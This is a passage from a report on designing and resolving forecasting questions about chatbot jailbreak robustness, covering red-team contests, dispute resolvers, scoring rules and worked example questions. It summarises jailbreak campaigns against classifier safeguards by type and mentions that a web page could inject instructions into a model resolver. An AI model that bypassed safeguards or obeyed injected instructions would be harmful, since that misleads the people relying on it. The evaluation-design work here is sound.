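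The other conditions rule out ways that a weak system can survive the test. The reward has to be large enough to justify the effort of an attack. Testers have to be able to see the system's replies and change their approach, or a weak system will look strong. The test needs a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of hours of work, because 500 hours squeezed into one week leave no time to build new tools or follow up an idea that only partly worked. Finally, the organiser has to announce the test in advance and report it whatever the result, to prevent selective publication.

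| Condition | Minimum wording |
|---|---|
| Effort | "Three teams from different organisations each work at least 170 hours. Before the contest, each team finds at least four of five breaks that the organiser has planted in other systems." |
| Incentive | "The organiser pays every tester by the hour and pays each team $50,000 for its first confirmed break." |
| Adaptation | "Testers see the system's full replies, know what kinds of safeguard it uses and may change their attacks at any time." |
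| Duration | "Testing lasts at least 60 days, and each team does at least 40 of its hours in the last 20 days." |
| Disclosure | "The organiser announces the test before it begins. Within 30 days of its end, the organiser publishes the hours worked, the number of claimed breaks and the reason for rejecting each one." |

The published record can describe the attacks by type, so that readers can't use it as instructions. The resolution criteria need a separate rule for a break that becomes known only after the question has resolved.

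Few organisers will pay for a contest like this often, but a fixed test can reduce the number they need. If the test finds a confirmed break that the threat model allows, the question can resolve No without a contest. A clean score should only qualify the system for the contest, because a fixed test is much better at exposing weak systems than at identifying strong ones.

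## Settling disputes and scoring the forecasts

People may dispute a contest's results even when its report is clear. A researcher may say that the judges rejected a real break, or the developer may say that they accepted one outside the threat model. Nobody can score the forecasts until someone with the authority to settle the dispute has done so.

### Who decides

The simplest resolver is the platform's staff. In its competitions, Metaculus decides the answer "at its sole discretion". Staff cost the question's writer nothing, but they rarely have the time or training to judge a jailbreak themselves. On an exchange, they may also have a conflict of interest. Kalshi, for example, has a trading arm, Kalshi Trading, that takes the other side of customers' bets. O'Boyle (2026) reports in *After Michigan Court Orders Kalshi To Void Trades* that critics say this undermines the exchange's claim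 to be neutral. Staff also make plain mistakes. Kalshi once settled some markets on American football teams' wins in error and at first refunded the winners only what they had paid. According to *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*, it paid them in full after a complaint that eventually drew more than a million views.

A named outside tester knows far more about attacks. It runs the test, applies the criteria and publishes the answer, which costs tens of thousands of dollars for a serious contest. But it has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to work for the developer again, or to announce a break if it wants publicity. Even an honest tester needs a second opinion, as the reversed verdicts on GPT-5.5 in FAR.AI's test showed.

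An expert panel can give that second opinion. Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions that it thinks may be among the most important 1% on the site. A council is one or more people, named in the criteria, who choose the answer that best fits the question. Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable. If three experts each spend ten hours on a dispute at an assumed $150 an hour, the panel costs $4,500. Many people who understand jailbreaks have worked for a developer, so members should declare such ties and not take part in the forecasting. It is unclear how often councils get an answer wrong.

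Polymarket leaves disputes to holders of the UMA token. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives this period as two hours to two days. If a dispute reaches a vote, the vote takes another 48 to 96 hours, and voters whom the system counts as wrong lose some of their tokens.

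This penalty gives voters a reason to side with the majority even when the majority is mistaken, as *SoK* (2025) points out. Voters usually converge on the truth because it is the obvious answer to agree on. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception from March 2025. A market with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April, resolved Yes although no qualifying agreement existed. A large token holder had swayed the vote, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

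Another problem is that some voters bet on the outcomes they help decide. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation linked at least 60% of active voters to live Polymarket accounts, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

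Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who posts a bond appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the tokens of those who voted for a wrong answer. In their simulation, a reward of about $120 or less attracted enough voters for 99% of the markets the system accepted, under their middle assumption about the cost of checking. A robustness dispute would probably cost more, since paying one specialist $150 an hour to read transcripts for four hours costs $600. Token holders also need public evidence, and testers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret.

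A language model is the cheapest resolver. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolve them the following January. The researchers work for FutureSearch, which built the system. Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. A forecaster hired by FutureSearch then checked a random 100 questions by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each, and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

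A model would probably do worse than that rate when settling robustness questions. Bosse and colleagues found it especially hard to verify that something had *not* happened when the news would barely have covered it. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no report of the event and concluded that it hadn't occurred. A model could easily make the same mistake when settling whether anybody broke a given chatbot before July.

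Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. The best agreed with the token vote 90% of the time and the worst 71%. These figures measure agreement with the vote, not accuracy, so a model that correctly answered No on the mineral deal would have been marked wrong. The models were poor at predicting disputes from a market's rules. The best was right 57% of the time on a sample where guessing scores 50%, so a question writer can't rely on such a model to predict whether a draft will lead to a dispute. When a model settles questions about prompt injection, there is the added risk that a web page it consults may contain instructions telling it what to answer.

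Most robustness questions are best settled by having one organisation run the attacks and a panel of three outsiders rule on any disputed break. A language model can look for reports that the panel has missed, and the platform's staff can enter the panel's answer. This costs more than relying on staff alone, but it keeps the people who search for breaks from judging their own work.

### The letter and the intent

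In the autumn of 2021, Kalshi ran a market on whether the United States would raise or suspend its debt ceiling before 14 October. The Treasury had warned that the country would otherwise default. By Kalshi's account, a Yes contract cost 19 cents on 6 October and jumped to 99 cents when politicians announced a deal. Congress passed the bill the next day, but President Biden didn't sign it until 14 October. The contract's terms, *DCEIL*, counted only a bill that had reached the status "Became Law" before that date, so the market resolved No, and anyone who had paid 99 cents for Yes because the country was clearly going to avoid default lost the full amount.

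Kalshi took a similar position in August 2022, after the president announced student debt relief. While its market on student debt forgiveness was still open, Kalshi told traders that forgiveness would count only if it came through an executive order or a law. A presidential memo or a new Department of Education rule would not count, even if it cancelled the same debts.

People who favour fixed rules think both decisions were right. Forecasters can read a contract but can't know what a resolver is thinking, and a resolver who is allowed to overrule the text can favour friends or give in to whoever complains loudest. Metaculus also follows the written text whenever it can.

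People who favour principles start from what the reader of the forecast needs. A company preparing for a default needed to know whether one was coming, and had no use for the hour of a signature. More rules don't always help, because each one creates a new boundary that an odd case can fall on. Companies have long found ways round the detailed rules in American accounting standards.

A common compromise is to follow the wording unless it is ambiguous, and then follow the intent. Under this rule, the debt-ceiling market would stay at No. The rule's weakness is that readers often disagree about whether the wording is clear.

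Suppose a question about a chatbot's robustness resolves No if anyone publishes "a break that others can reproduce" by the end of the year. In November, a university team announces that it has found a universal jailbreak for the chatbot. It publishes the success rates but withholds the prompts because criminals could use them. This case is awkward to resolve because others may not be able to reproduce the jailbreak without the prompts.

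Read literally, the question counts the chatbot as unbroken, because the team has published nothing that others can reproduce. This is a bad result, because it penalises forecasters for the team's responsible behaviour and tempts anyone who bet on a break to leak the prompts. The chatbot is broken in the sense the question intended, but the resolver would have to take the team's word for it, and some announced jailbreaks turn out to be trivial. A better rule avoids both problems: "A break counts if two members of the panel reproduce it from material that they receive in confidence."

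In the other case, the developer reports in its release notes that an employee found a universal jailbreak and that engineers have fixed it. No outsider has seen the jailbreak, and the criteria require confirmation by an independent judge. A resolver who follows the intent of the question would probably count the break, because companies have little reason to invent failures in their own products. But the employee may have read confidential documents about the safeguards. If so, and if the threat model limits the attacker to public information, the break falls outside it, and applying the criteria as written prevents a mistake.

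The criteria could say: "The developer's written confirmation is enough to establish a break if it states that the attack stayed within every limit on the attacker, but the developer's denial does not settle whether a break occurred." A confirmation deserves more weight because it usually hurts the company, while a denial helps it. The confirmation should cover only whether the break occurred, since developers have an interest in how severely their own failures are rated.

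In both cases a written rule does what the supporters of principles want, and forecasters can read it in advance. Fixed rules are therefore the better basis for robustness questions, but each question should also state its purpose in one sentence, such as "This question is meant to measure whether outsiders can misuse the public chatbot." The panel should use that sentence only for cases the rules don't cover.

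### Evidence that arrives late

Polymarket asked whether Strategy, a company known for buying bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only on 1 June. That day, Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." After two challenges, UMA token holders upheld No with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The losing traders argued that the question was about when the company sold and that Polymarket had changed the rules after they had bet.

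Both readings would have made a workable question. The fault was that the criteria had one deadline and needed two, one for the event and one for the evidence. Breaks need the same distinction, because researchers often give a developer weeks to repair a flaw before they publish it. Each late event therefore needs its own clause (the dates are placeholders):

| What happens | Sample clause |
|---|---|
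| Someone reveals a recent break soon after the deadline | "A break counts if the attack succeeded by 31 December and the panel receives proof of this by 31 March. Any answer before then is provisional." |
| Someone invents a new attack after a Yes | "An attack that first succeeded after 31 December does not change the answer." |
| A secret break comes to light years later | "After 31 March the scores are final. If the panel later confirms an earlier break, the platform adds a dated note to the question." |
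| The tester closes | "If the tester closes before it reports, the reserve tester named here has 90 days to run the same test. If it doesn't, the platform annuls the question." |

A researcher can keep an attack secret and still prove its date. Before the deadline, she sends the panel a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file containing the attack and the chatbot's replies. The code doesn't reveal the file's contents, but when she later hands over the file, anyone can check that it matches the code. The panel still has to confirm that the replies are genuine, for example from the developer's logs.

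Metaculus sometimes re-resolves a question when it finds that the answer was wrong "given the information available at the time". A break that its finder kept secret for four years wasn't available information, so Metaculus would probably let the old answer stand. Reopening the scores would also be unfair to people who have already won or lost prizes because of them. But researchers who use old questions as data need to know that the system had been broken, so the clause requires a note.

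If the organization due to test an AI system shuts down and the question doesn't name a replacement, Metaculus' administrators try to find a functional equivalent. That works for unemployment figures, since another agency's figures will be much the same. But two teams of attackers can differ enormously in skill, so the question writer should choose a backup tester before forecasting starts.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

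Once a question has an answer, a scoring rule turns each probability into a number. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared distance between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

$$(p-o)^2$$

The logarithmic score is $-\ln p$ if the answer is Yes and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is No. With this sign convention, lower scores are better.

| Forecast of Yes | Brier, if Yes | Brier, if No | Logarithmic, if Yes | Logarithmic, if No |
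|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 46% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99.9% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.91 |

The best model in Bosse and colleagues' study had an average Brier score of 0.134. About 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so someone who answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by entering what they believe. If the true chance of Yes is $q$, the expected Brier score is

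$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $p=q$.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme confidence. A wrong forecast of 99.9% scores barely worse than a wrong forecast of 99% on the Brier score, but much worse on the logarithmic score (6.91 against 4.61). The logarithmic score therefore suits questions where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand matters, such as whether a break would let an attacker empty bank accounts. It also penalizes confident forecasters more when the resolver makes a mistake. If the resolver gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of the facts should enter only 98%.

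Only a break can resolve the question "No break within a year" early. When a question closes early on Metaculus, forecasters keep only the points they have built up until then. Crediting them for the remaining months as well would give far more weight to the forecasts in place at the moment of a break, so everybody would have a reason to exaggerate the chance of one.

### Annulment and the track record

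Metaculus has two labels for closing a question without an answer. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict. "Annulled" means that the facts are clear but the question doesn't say what to do with them, or that one of its assumptions has failed. Bosse and colleagues say that about 8% of past Metaculus questions ended without an answer, and estimate the share at about 4% for their own questions.

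Annulling questions at random only shortens a track record, but annulling them selectively can change which forecaster looks better. Suppose a forecasting site posts one question for each of 100 AI systems, on whether it will survive testing, and testers break 40 of them. One forecaster gives every system an 80% chance of surviving, and another gives every system 60%. In 20 of the 40 broken cases, the developer disputes the break and the site annuls the question to avoid a quarrel.

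| Forecast for every system | Average Brier score, all 100 questions | Average Brier score, the 80 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% survive | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 60% survive | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The forecaster who said 60% was exactly right about the systems. After the annulments, 75% of the remaining systems have survived, so the overconfident forecaster has the better score. Anyone studying the site's record would also overestimate how robust AI systems are.

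Traders who expect to lose have a reason to call for annulment. A commenter on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post on Manifold, takes a trader's demand for annulment as a strong sign that the market should have an answer. The post suggests that a market's creator can resolve a partial outcome to a probability, such as 75% Yes. Kalshi settled a market on Cardi B's Super Bowl appearance in a similar way. According to Briefly's *'CFTC complaint filed' over Kalshi Cardi B Super Bowl decision*, it paid 26 cents for each Yes contract and 74 cents for each No, the last prices before it stopped trading. But a price from before the dispute is a poor measure of what happened, and a panel's own estimate would be better.

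When money is involved, cancelling a bet also affects people who relied on it. In July 2026 a Michigan court told Kalshi to void certain trades with the state's residents, and the CFTC blocked it. O'Boyle quotes the regulator's concern that traders would fear having their trades "unwound a week — or a year — later". That dispute was about gambling law, but a forecasting site that annuls questions too readily would lose users' trust in the same way.

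The criteria should list the grounds for annulment in advance, such as a test that never took place. The people who decide whether to annul a question shouldn't know which forecasters would gain. The site should publish a reason for every annulment and recalculate its track record twice, counting the annulled questions first as Yes and then as No. If the ranking of forecasters changes, readers know that the annulments mattered.

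### The question's probability and the milestone's

Even with a perfect resolver, a forecast about a test is not a forecast about the system, as the example of the university's image classifier showed. Suppose a well-informed forecaster thinks that a system has a 10% chance of being robust within the attack budget. The question resolves Yes if a contest finds no break, and the contest's detection power, its chance of finding a break that exists, is 60%. A robust system always passes. One that isn't robust passes 40% of the time, so the probability of Yes is

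$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.46$$

The right forecast is 46%, more than four times the chance that the system is robust. A forecaster who enters her 10% estimate that the system is robust has an expected Brier score of 0.38, compared with 0.25 for an equally informed colleague who enters 46%. The scoring rule is working properly, since it rewards accurate forecasts of how the question will resolve as written.

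Readers can work backwards from the forecast $P$ to the probability $r$ that the system is robust, if they know the detection power $d$:

$$r = \frac{P-(1-d)}{d}$$

The answer depends heavily on $d$. With $P = 46\%$, the system has a 2% chance of being robust if the detection power is 55%, and a 23% chance if it is 70%. Two readers who disagree slightly about how good the testers are at finding flaws could draw very different conclusions from the same forecast.

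Separate questions can supply the missing information. The forecasts below all follow from the example and one added assumption, that two more years of public attacks would find 80% of the breaks the contest missed.

| Linked question | Forecast | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Will the contest end without a confirmed break? | 46% | The system and the testers together |
| What share of the breaks planted in other systems will the testers find? | 60% | The testers |
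| If the contest finds no break, will the system also survive the next two years? | 37% | Whether the contest missed something |

The first two forecasts give the 10% through the formula. The third provides a check. Multiplying 46% by 37% gives a 17% chance that the system survives both the contest and the following two years. A robust system would survive both, so its chance of being robust can't be higher than 17%. If forecasters' answers implied a 30% chance through the formula and 17% through the check, at least one of the forecasts would have to be wrong. (This assumes that the judges never accept a false break, and that the later attacks target the same version of the system under the same threat model.)

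Metaculus can ask the third question as a conditional pair, which links two yes-or-no questions and collects forecasts on the second for each possible answer to the first. If the contest produces a break, Metaculus annuls the forecasts conditional on a clean result. This doesn't distort the record, because forecasters knew the condition in advance and gave their probabilities on that assumption.

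### Questions about dates

The question "When will a system first pass the contest?" may never have an answer. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that a system will pass by the end of 2030 and a 70% chance that this will happen later or never. If the site scores forecasts only after a system passes, the 70% can't add to her score in the foreseeable future. Her best strategy is to spread all her probability over the years before 2031, as though a system were certain to pass by then.

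An open upper bound avoids this. Forecasters can put probability on "after 31 December 2030", and the question resolves to that answer if no defence has passed by then. Metaculus did this with a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster, which resolved as later than 29 March 2022. In the robustness example, the forecaster who put 70% after the bound would get a logarithmic score of 0.36 in January 2031, and one who put 10% there would get 2.30. Question 2644, on image recognition, closes at the end of 2030 and would need such an answer if no qualifying defence has appeared by then.

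A set of yes-or-no questions with successive deadlines also works, and it lets forecasters learn from their first score sooner. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket trades, calls such a set a deadline ladder. A single deadline can't separate whether something will happen from when. A 20% chance by 2028 could mean a 25% chance that it ever happens, with four-fifths of that chance falling before the deadline, or an 80% chance that it ever happens, with a quarter of that chance falling by then. Adding a later deadline helps to tell these apart, because under the first view the forecast for that deadline can't exceed 25%.

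The criteria must also specify which date counts. *Whether Is Not When* dates each event by the first report on the web that meets the market's rule, because Polymarket's formal resolution comes later and its timing depends on how long the process takes. For a robustness contest, the last day of testing is better than the day the report appears, because publication delays shouldn't affect anyone's score.

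### Scoring without a resolver

No contest can settle whether a system is robust in the strict sense. A site can still reward careful answers by scoring forecasters against each other, a method called reciprocal scoring. The site divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and asks each person to predict the other group's median answer. If a forecaster predicts $x$ and the other group's median is $m$, the score is $(x-m)^2$.

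The method relies on everyone expecting the other group to be careful. If both groups have read the same test reports, the best guess at the other group's answer is usually one's own honest estimate. (Metaculus' peer scores also compare forecasters with one another, but only after the question has an answer.)

It has the same flaw that *SoK* finds in token votes, because it rewards people for agreeing. Suppose a tester privately knows of a jailbreak that works, so she is certain that the system isn't robust. She expects the other group, which hasn't heard of it, to say 40%. If she enters 0%, her score is 0.16, which is worse than the 0 she would get for entering 40%. The method penalises her for using the most valuable information anyone has. The forecasters could also collude by agreeing beforehand to all answer 50%.

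The organiser can reduce both problems by paying a separate reward to anyone who brings the panel a confirmed break, and by showing both groups the panel's finding before they answer. The organiser can also ask the same people about contests that will have a result, and check whether those who predict the other group's answers well also predict the contests well. If they don't, their median shows only what forecasters expect each other to say.

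## A worked example: from a vague claim to a set of questions

Suppose somebody sends a forecasting site this claim: "By the end of 2029, a widely used AI system will be robust against unrestricted attack." The questions that follow are invented examples.

### The first draft and its faults

A writer in a hurry might submit this:

> Will a widely used AI system be robust against unrestricted attack by the end of 2029? This question resolves Yes if credible sources report before January 1, 2030 that at least one widely used AI system withstands all known jailbreaks and prompt injections. Otherwise, it resolves No.

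The draft has a date, a source and a default answer, but forecasters could argue about nearly every other phrase in it.

| First draft | Objection | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| "widely used AI system" | An email spam filter qualifies | A general-purpose chatbot that at least 50 million people used in the previous month |
| "unrestricted attack" | No system survives unlimited time and money | Any input, within stated limits on hours, requests and money |
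| "robust", "withstands" | A chatbot that refuses everything passes, and one trivial reply could fail a good one | A minimum level of usefulness and a minimum severity for a break |
| "all known" | A developer can block the known attacks one by one | Any attack that the testers can devise |
| "jailbreaks and prompt injections" | The two need different evidence | Jailbreaks only |
| "credible sources report" | Sources contradict each other | One published report by an independent organiser |

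The user threshold should be low enough to include several companies' products, and 50 million probably is. In June 2026 Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A fixed number should be adequate over three years. A relative threshold would keep pace with growth, but the resolver would have to find two companies' user numbers instead of one. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of draft forecasting questions, uses a relative threshold to define a "leading lab", comparing the lab's training runs with the largest ever.

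"Credible sources" is probably the worst phrase in the draft. Davies remarked that models look very easy to break if you go by social media, and perhaps very hard to break if you go by companies' papers. A resolver could justify either answer by choosing which sources to read.

Prompt injection deserves a separate set of questions, because judges would need logs of what the assistant did and what its owner had authorised.

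With these changes, the second draft reads:

> Will a chatbot with 50 million monthly users withstand a 90-day expert jailbreak test by December 31, 2029, while remaining useful? The question resolves Yes if an independent organisation reports that four teams attacked the chatbot for 2,000 hours in total without a confirmed jailbreak, and that it still answered the required share of harmless requests. Otherwise, it resolves No.

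A resolver could settle this from one report in a few minutes, but a forecast on it would be hard to interpret. One forecaster might say 10% because they see a 20% chance that anyone runs the test and a 50% chance that the chatbot passes. Another, with less confidence in the safeguards, might say 10% because they see a 90% chance of a test and an 11% chance of passing. A Yes also wouldn't show whether the chatbot could resist a larger attack than the test allowed. The writer therefore needs three separate questions, on whether the test takes place, whether the chatbot passes, and whether experts consider the broader claim true.

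### Choosing the numbers

The number of hours comes from the best-documented attack on a strong defence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of Anthropic's filters. Bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it, and found one attack that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions. That attack took 30 hours to find, but a test budget has to be based on the full 1,736 hours because nobody knows in advance which attacker will succeed.

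If such breaks turn up at random, once every 1,736 hours on average, a test of 500 hours has a 25% chance of finding one and a test of 2,000 hours has a 68% chance. Experts who work twice as fast as the bounty hunters would raise the second figure to 90%. That assumption seems modest. On an earlier version of the filters, the bounty programme produced no attack that answered all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The questions therefore require 2,000 hours, split between four teams. (One break is thin evidence. It is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anything from about 310 to nearly 70,000 hours.)

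The teams also have to log their hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effort in Anthropic's first bounty from usage records, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. An interval that wide would not settle whether a test had met a 5,000-hour minimum.

At one break per 198,000 attempts, 600,000 requests give a 95% chance of at least one break. The bounty hunters made about 114 attempts an hour, so 2,000 hours of similar work would use 228,000 requests and leave the rest for automated searches. The teams may also spend $200,000 on computing, about 14 times the $14,200 lower bound that Timm and colleagues calculated for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Three people working full time would need about a month to work a team's 500 hours. A 90-day test gives them three times as long, so they can build tools and return to ideas that partly worked.

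A team that works 500 hours at $150 an hour gives up $75,000 in other earnings, and with a 25% chance of success it would need a prize of $300,000 to break even. If the organiser pays the team that $75,000 as wages, the prize only has to make reporting a break more attractive than saving it for another bounty. A prize of $100,000 is nearly three times the highest bounty in Cunningham and colleagues' campaigns, where the top bounties were $25,000 to $35,000.

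For severity, a break must get the system to answer at least 75% of the requests in one subject, as in FAR.AI's test. The threshold can change the result, since Cunningham and colleagues' system survives if a break must get answers to all eight questions but fails if six are enough. The test in this example uses 40 requests because eight are too few. A technique that works on 60% of requests has a 32% chance of succeeding on at least six out of eight, but only a 4% chance of succeeding on at least 30 out of 40.

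A reply passes if it earns at least half the marks in a scheme that experts wrote beforehand. Both of Anthropic's studies also set the pass mark at half, measured against a model without safeguards. Judges should give marks only for correct content, because an attack can make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised exam questions the way one jailbreak does, Claude Opus 4's score on a science exam fell from 74% to 32%.

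The limit on everyday refusals, 1% or 20 in 2,000 requests, is based on measured rates. After Anthropic's first bounty, Sharma and colleagues tested a less restrictive version of the filters, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The limit is therefore generous, but a chatbot that refuses 2% of such requests would almost certainly exceed it.

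The chatbot must answer at least 80% of legitimate requests in the subjects under attack. In the worst case, where every diverted answer was useless, Fable 5 would have been far below this threshold at launch and just above it after its August 2026 update, which cut diverted biology queries by about 85%.

FAR.AI's labelling results suggest how many judges a disputed break needs. Two labellers who decided independently whether replies were real jailbreaks had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) If each labeller makes independent mistakes at rate $e$ and about half the replies are real jailbreaks, then

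$$\kappa = (1-2e)^2$$

so $e$ is about 5%. A majority of three such judges would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

The broader claim is harder to judge. Suppose each of five panel members is wrong 20% of the time, and 10% of the systems they consider are truly robust. If three votes are enough for a Yes, a Yes is correct 64% of the time. Requiring four votes raises that to 92%, but it also raises the share of robust systems the panel misses from 6% to 26%. Four votes is the better rule here because people may rely on a Yes when deciding what to trust the chatbot with.

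The test would cost $300,000 in wages, $200,000 in computing and up to $400,000 in prizes, plus the judges' fees. Funding is far from certain, so the first question is worth asking.

### The three questions

| Question A | |
|---|---|
| Headline | "Will an independent organisation complete a 90-day jailbreak test of a chatbot with 50 million monthly users by December 31, 2029?" |
| Criteria | "Resolves Yes if an organisation that the developer doesn't control completes a qualifying test by that date. Otherwise No. In a qualifying test, four teams from different organisations attack one chatbot for 2,000 logged hours in total, over at least 90 days. They may send any input through the public service, up to 600,000 requests, and spend up to $200,000 on computing. The organiser pays them by the hour and pays each team $100,000 for its first confirmed break." |
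| Fine print | "Each team has a member who has found a break that the developer of a leading model confirmed, and each team finds at least four of five breaks planted in other systems. The organiser announces the test 30 days ahead. The developer gives written permission and agrees to keep the tested version available to the teams. If the developer changes that version, the test starts again, at most once. User numbers come from the developer or, failing that, a major news agency. If several tests qualify, the first to begin counts." |
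| Dates | Opens January 15, 2027; closes December 30, 2029; resolves by January 31, 2030 |
| Resolver | The platform's staff, from the organiser's public report |

| Question B | |
|---|---|
| Headline | "If an independent 90-day jailbreak test of a chatbot with 50 million monthly users takes place by December 31, 2029, will the chatbot stay useful and unbroken?" |
| Criteria | "Resolves Yes if the judges confirm no break and the chatbot meets both usefulness limits. Resolves No if they confirm a break or the chatbot misses a limit. If nobody completes a qualifying test, the platform annuls the question. A break is one technique that gets passing answers to at least 30 of 40 sealed requests in one subject." |
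| Fine print | "The subjects are cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons. The organiser writes the requests and mark schemes, and uses only requests that no tool on its dated comparison list can answer. Two of three judges must reproduce the break from material they receive in confidence. A break counts whichever part of the service failed. The chatbot may refuse or evade at most 20 of 2,000 everyday requests, and must answer at least 80% of 200 legitimate requests in each subject." The full definition of a qualifying test follows. |
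| Dates | Opens January 15, 2027; closes when the test begins; resolves by March 31, 2030 |
| Resolver | Three judges whom the organiser names before the test |

| Question C | |
|---|---|
| Headline | "Will an expert panel judge that a chatbot with 50 million monthly users was robust against jailbreaks on December 31, 2029?" |
| Criteria | "Five panel members each estimate the chance that an outside team with 4,000 hours and $400,000 of computing would have failed to break a given chatbot as it stood on that date. Resolves Yes if at least four members put the chance at 80% or more for the same chatbot. Otherwise No." |
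| Fine print | "This question is meant to measure whether outsiders could misuse the best-defended popular chatbot. The panel may use any evidence it receives by June 30, 2030, including attacks that somebody invented after the deadline, if they work on the December 2029 version. The panel votes whether or not a qualifying test took place. Members declare their ties to developers and don't forecast on the question. Two reserves replace absent members." The definition of a break and the usefulness limits follow. |
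| Dates | Opens January 15, 2027; closes December 31, 2029; resolves by July 31, 2030 |
| Resolver | The panel, whose five members and two reserves the writer names before the question opens |

Question B repeats the definition of a test because Metaculus doesn't want one question to depend on the text of another. Question B closes when the test begins so that nobody can use a leaked result. Metaculus recommends a similar rule for rocket launches, where the question closes retroactively if necessary. The organiser writes the sealed requests because a developer could pick requests that its filters handle well. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious queries, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

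The clause about which part of the service failed is based on a case from Anthropic's first bounty. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count it, since they were testing the filter. A criminal wouldn't care which component had failed, so question B counts it.

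Question C doubles the attacker's hours and computing, because a chatbot that barely passes the test shouldn't qualify as robust in the broader sense. The panel is a version of the "resolution council" that many questions in *Long list of AI questions* are worded for.

### Ten scenarios

Rethink Priorities calls a question misaligned when its literal wording diverges from its intent. Before the questions open, the writer can look for such cases by imagining awkward events and working out how each question would resolve.

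| Scenario | A | B | C | Matches the intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the contest | No | Annulled | Probably No, for lack of evidence | Yes |
| A team claims a break, but the judges can't reproduce it | Yes | Yes | The panel weighs the claim | Yes, if the system hasn't changed |
| The developer patches the system after a team finds a break but before the judges confirm it | Yes, after a restart | Yes, if the second run is clean | The panel decides | No |
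| The break gives nothing that weaker tools lack | Yes | Yes | The panel ignores the break | Yes |
| The chatbot refuses ordinary requests | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The organiser closes on day 70, after the judges have confirmed a break | No | Annulled | Probably No | No |
| Somebody finds a new attack on January 31, 2030 | Yes | Yes | Probably No, if it works on the December version | Yes |
| The prize is too small, so only weak teams apply | No | Annulled | Probably No | Yes |
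| An organiser meets the 2,000 hours by running 2,000 copies of an AI agent for an hour | Yes | Yes, if they find nothing | The panel decides | No |
| The developer withdraws the model on day 40 | No | Annulled | The panel decides | No |

The January attack shouldn't change B, which covers one test. It should count against the chatbot in C, because the weakness was already there in December. The weak teams aren't a problem because they fail on the planted breaks, so no qualifying test takes place.

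The question resolves incorrectly in four scenarios. The restart clause was meant to stop a developer from improving the system during the test, but it also lets the developer erase a successful attack from the results. A patch can also leave outsiders unable to check the final version, as happened with GPT-5.5.

The closure and the withdrawal expose a worse mistake, which is that Question A requires a *completed* test. A developer who hears about a break can withdraw the model before the test ends, so that B is annulled instead of resolving No. Forecasters who expected a break would then lose the credit they had earned. To fix this, A should require only that a test has started, so that B can resolve No at any time afterwards. But developers don't always choose to withdraw a model, as the government's order against Fable 5 showed, so the repaired questions allow for a pause.

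The AI agents meet the hours requirement without the human thought it was meant to ensure. Banning them would be unrealistic, since attackers already use AI. Pliny the Liberator attributed his disputed bypass of Fable 5 to prompting with several agents, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

| Clause | Repaired wording |
|---|---|
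| What A covers | "Resolves Yes if a qualifying test begins by July 31, 2029. A test begins when the organiser holds the full budget and the first team starts work." |
| Early end of the test | "A confirmed break resolves B No even if the test never finishes. If the developer withdraws from the test by choice, B also resolves No." |
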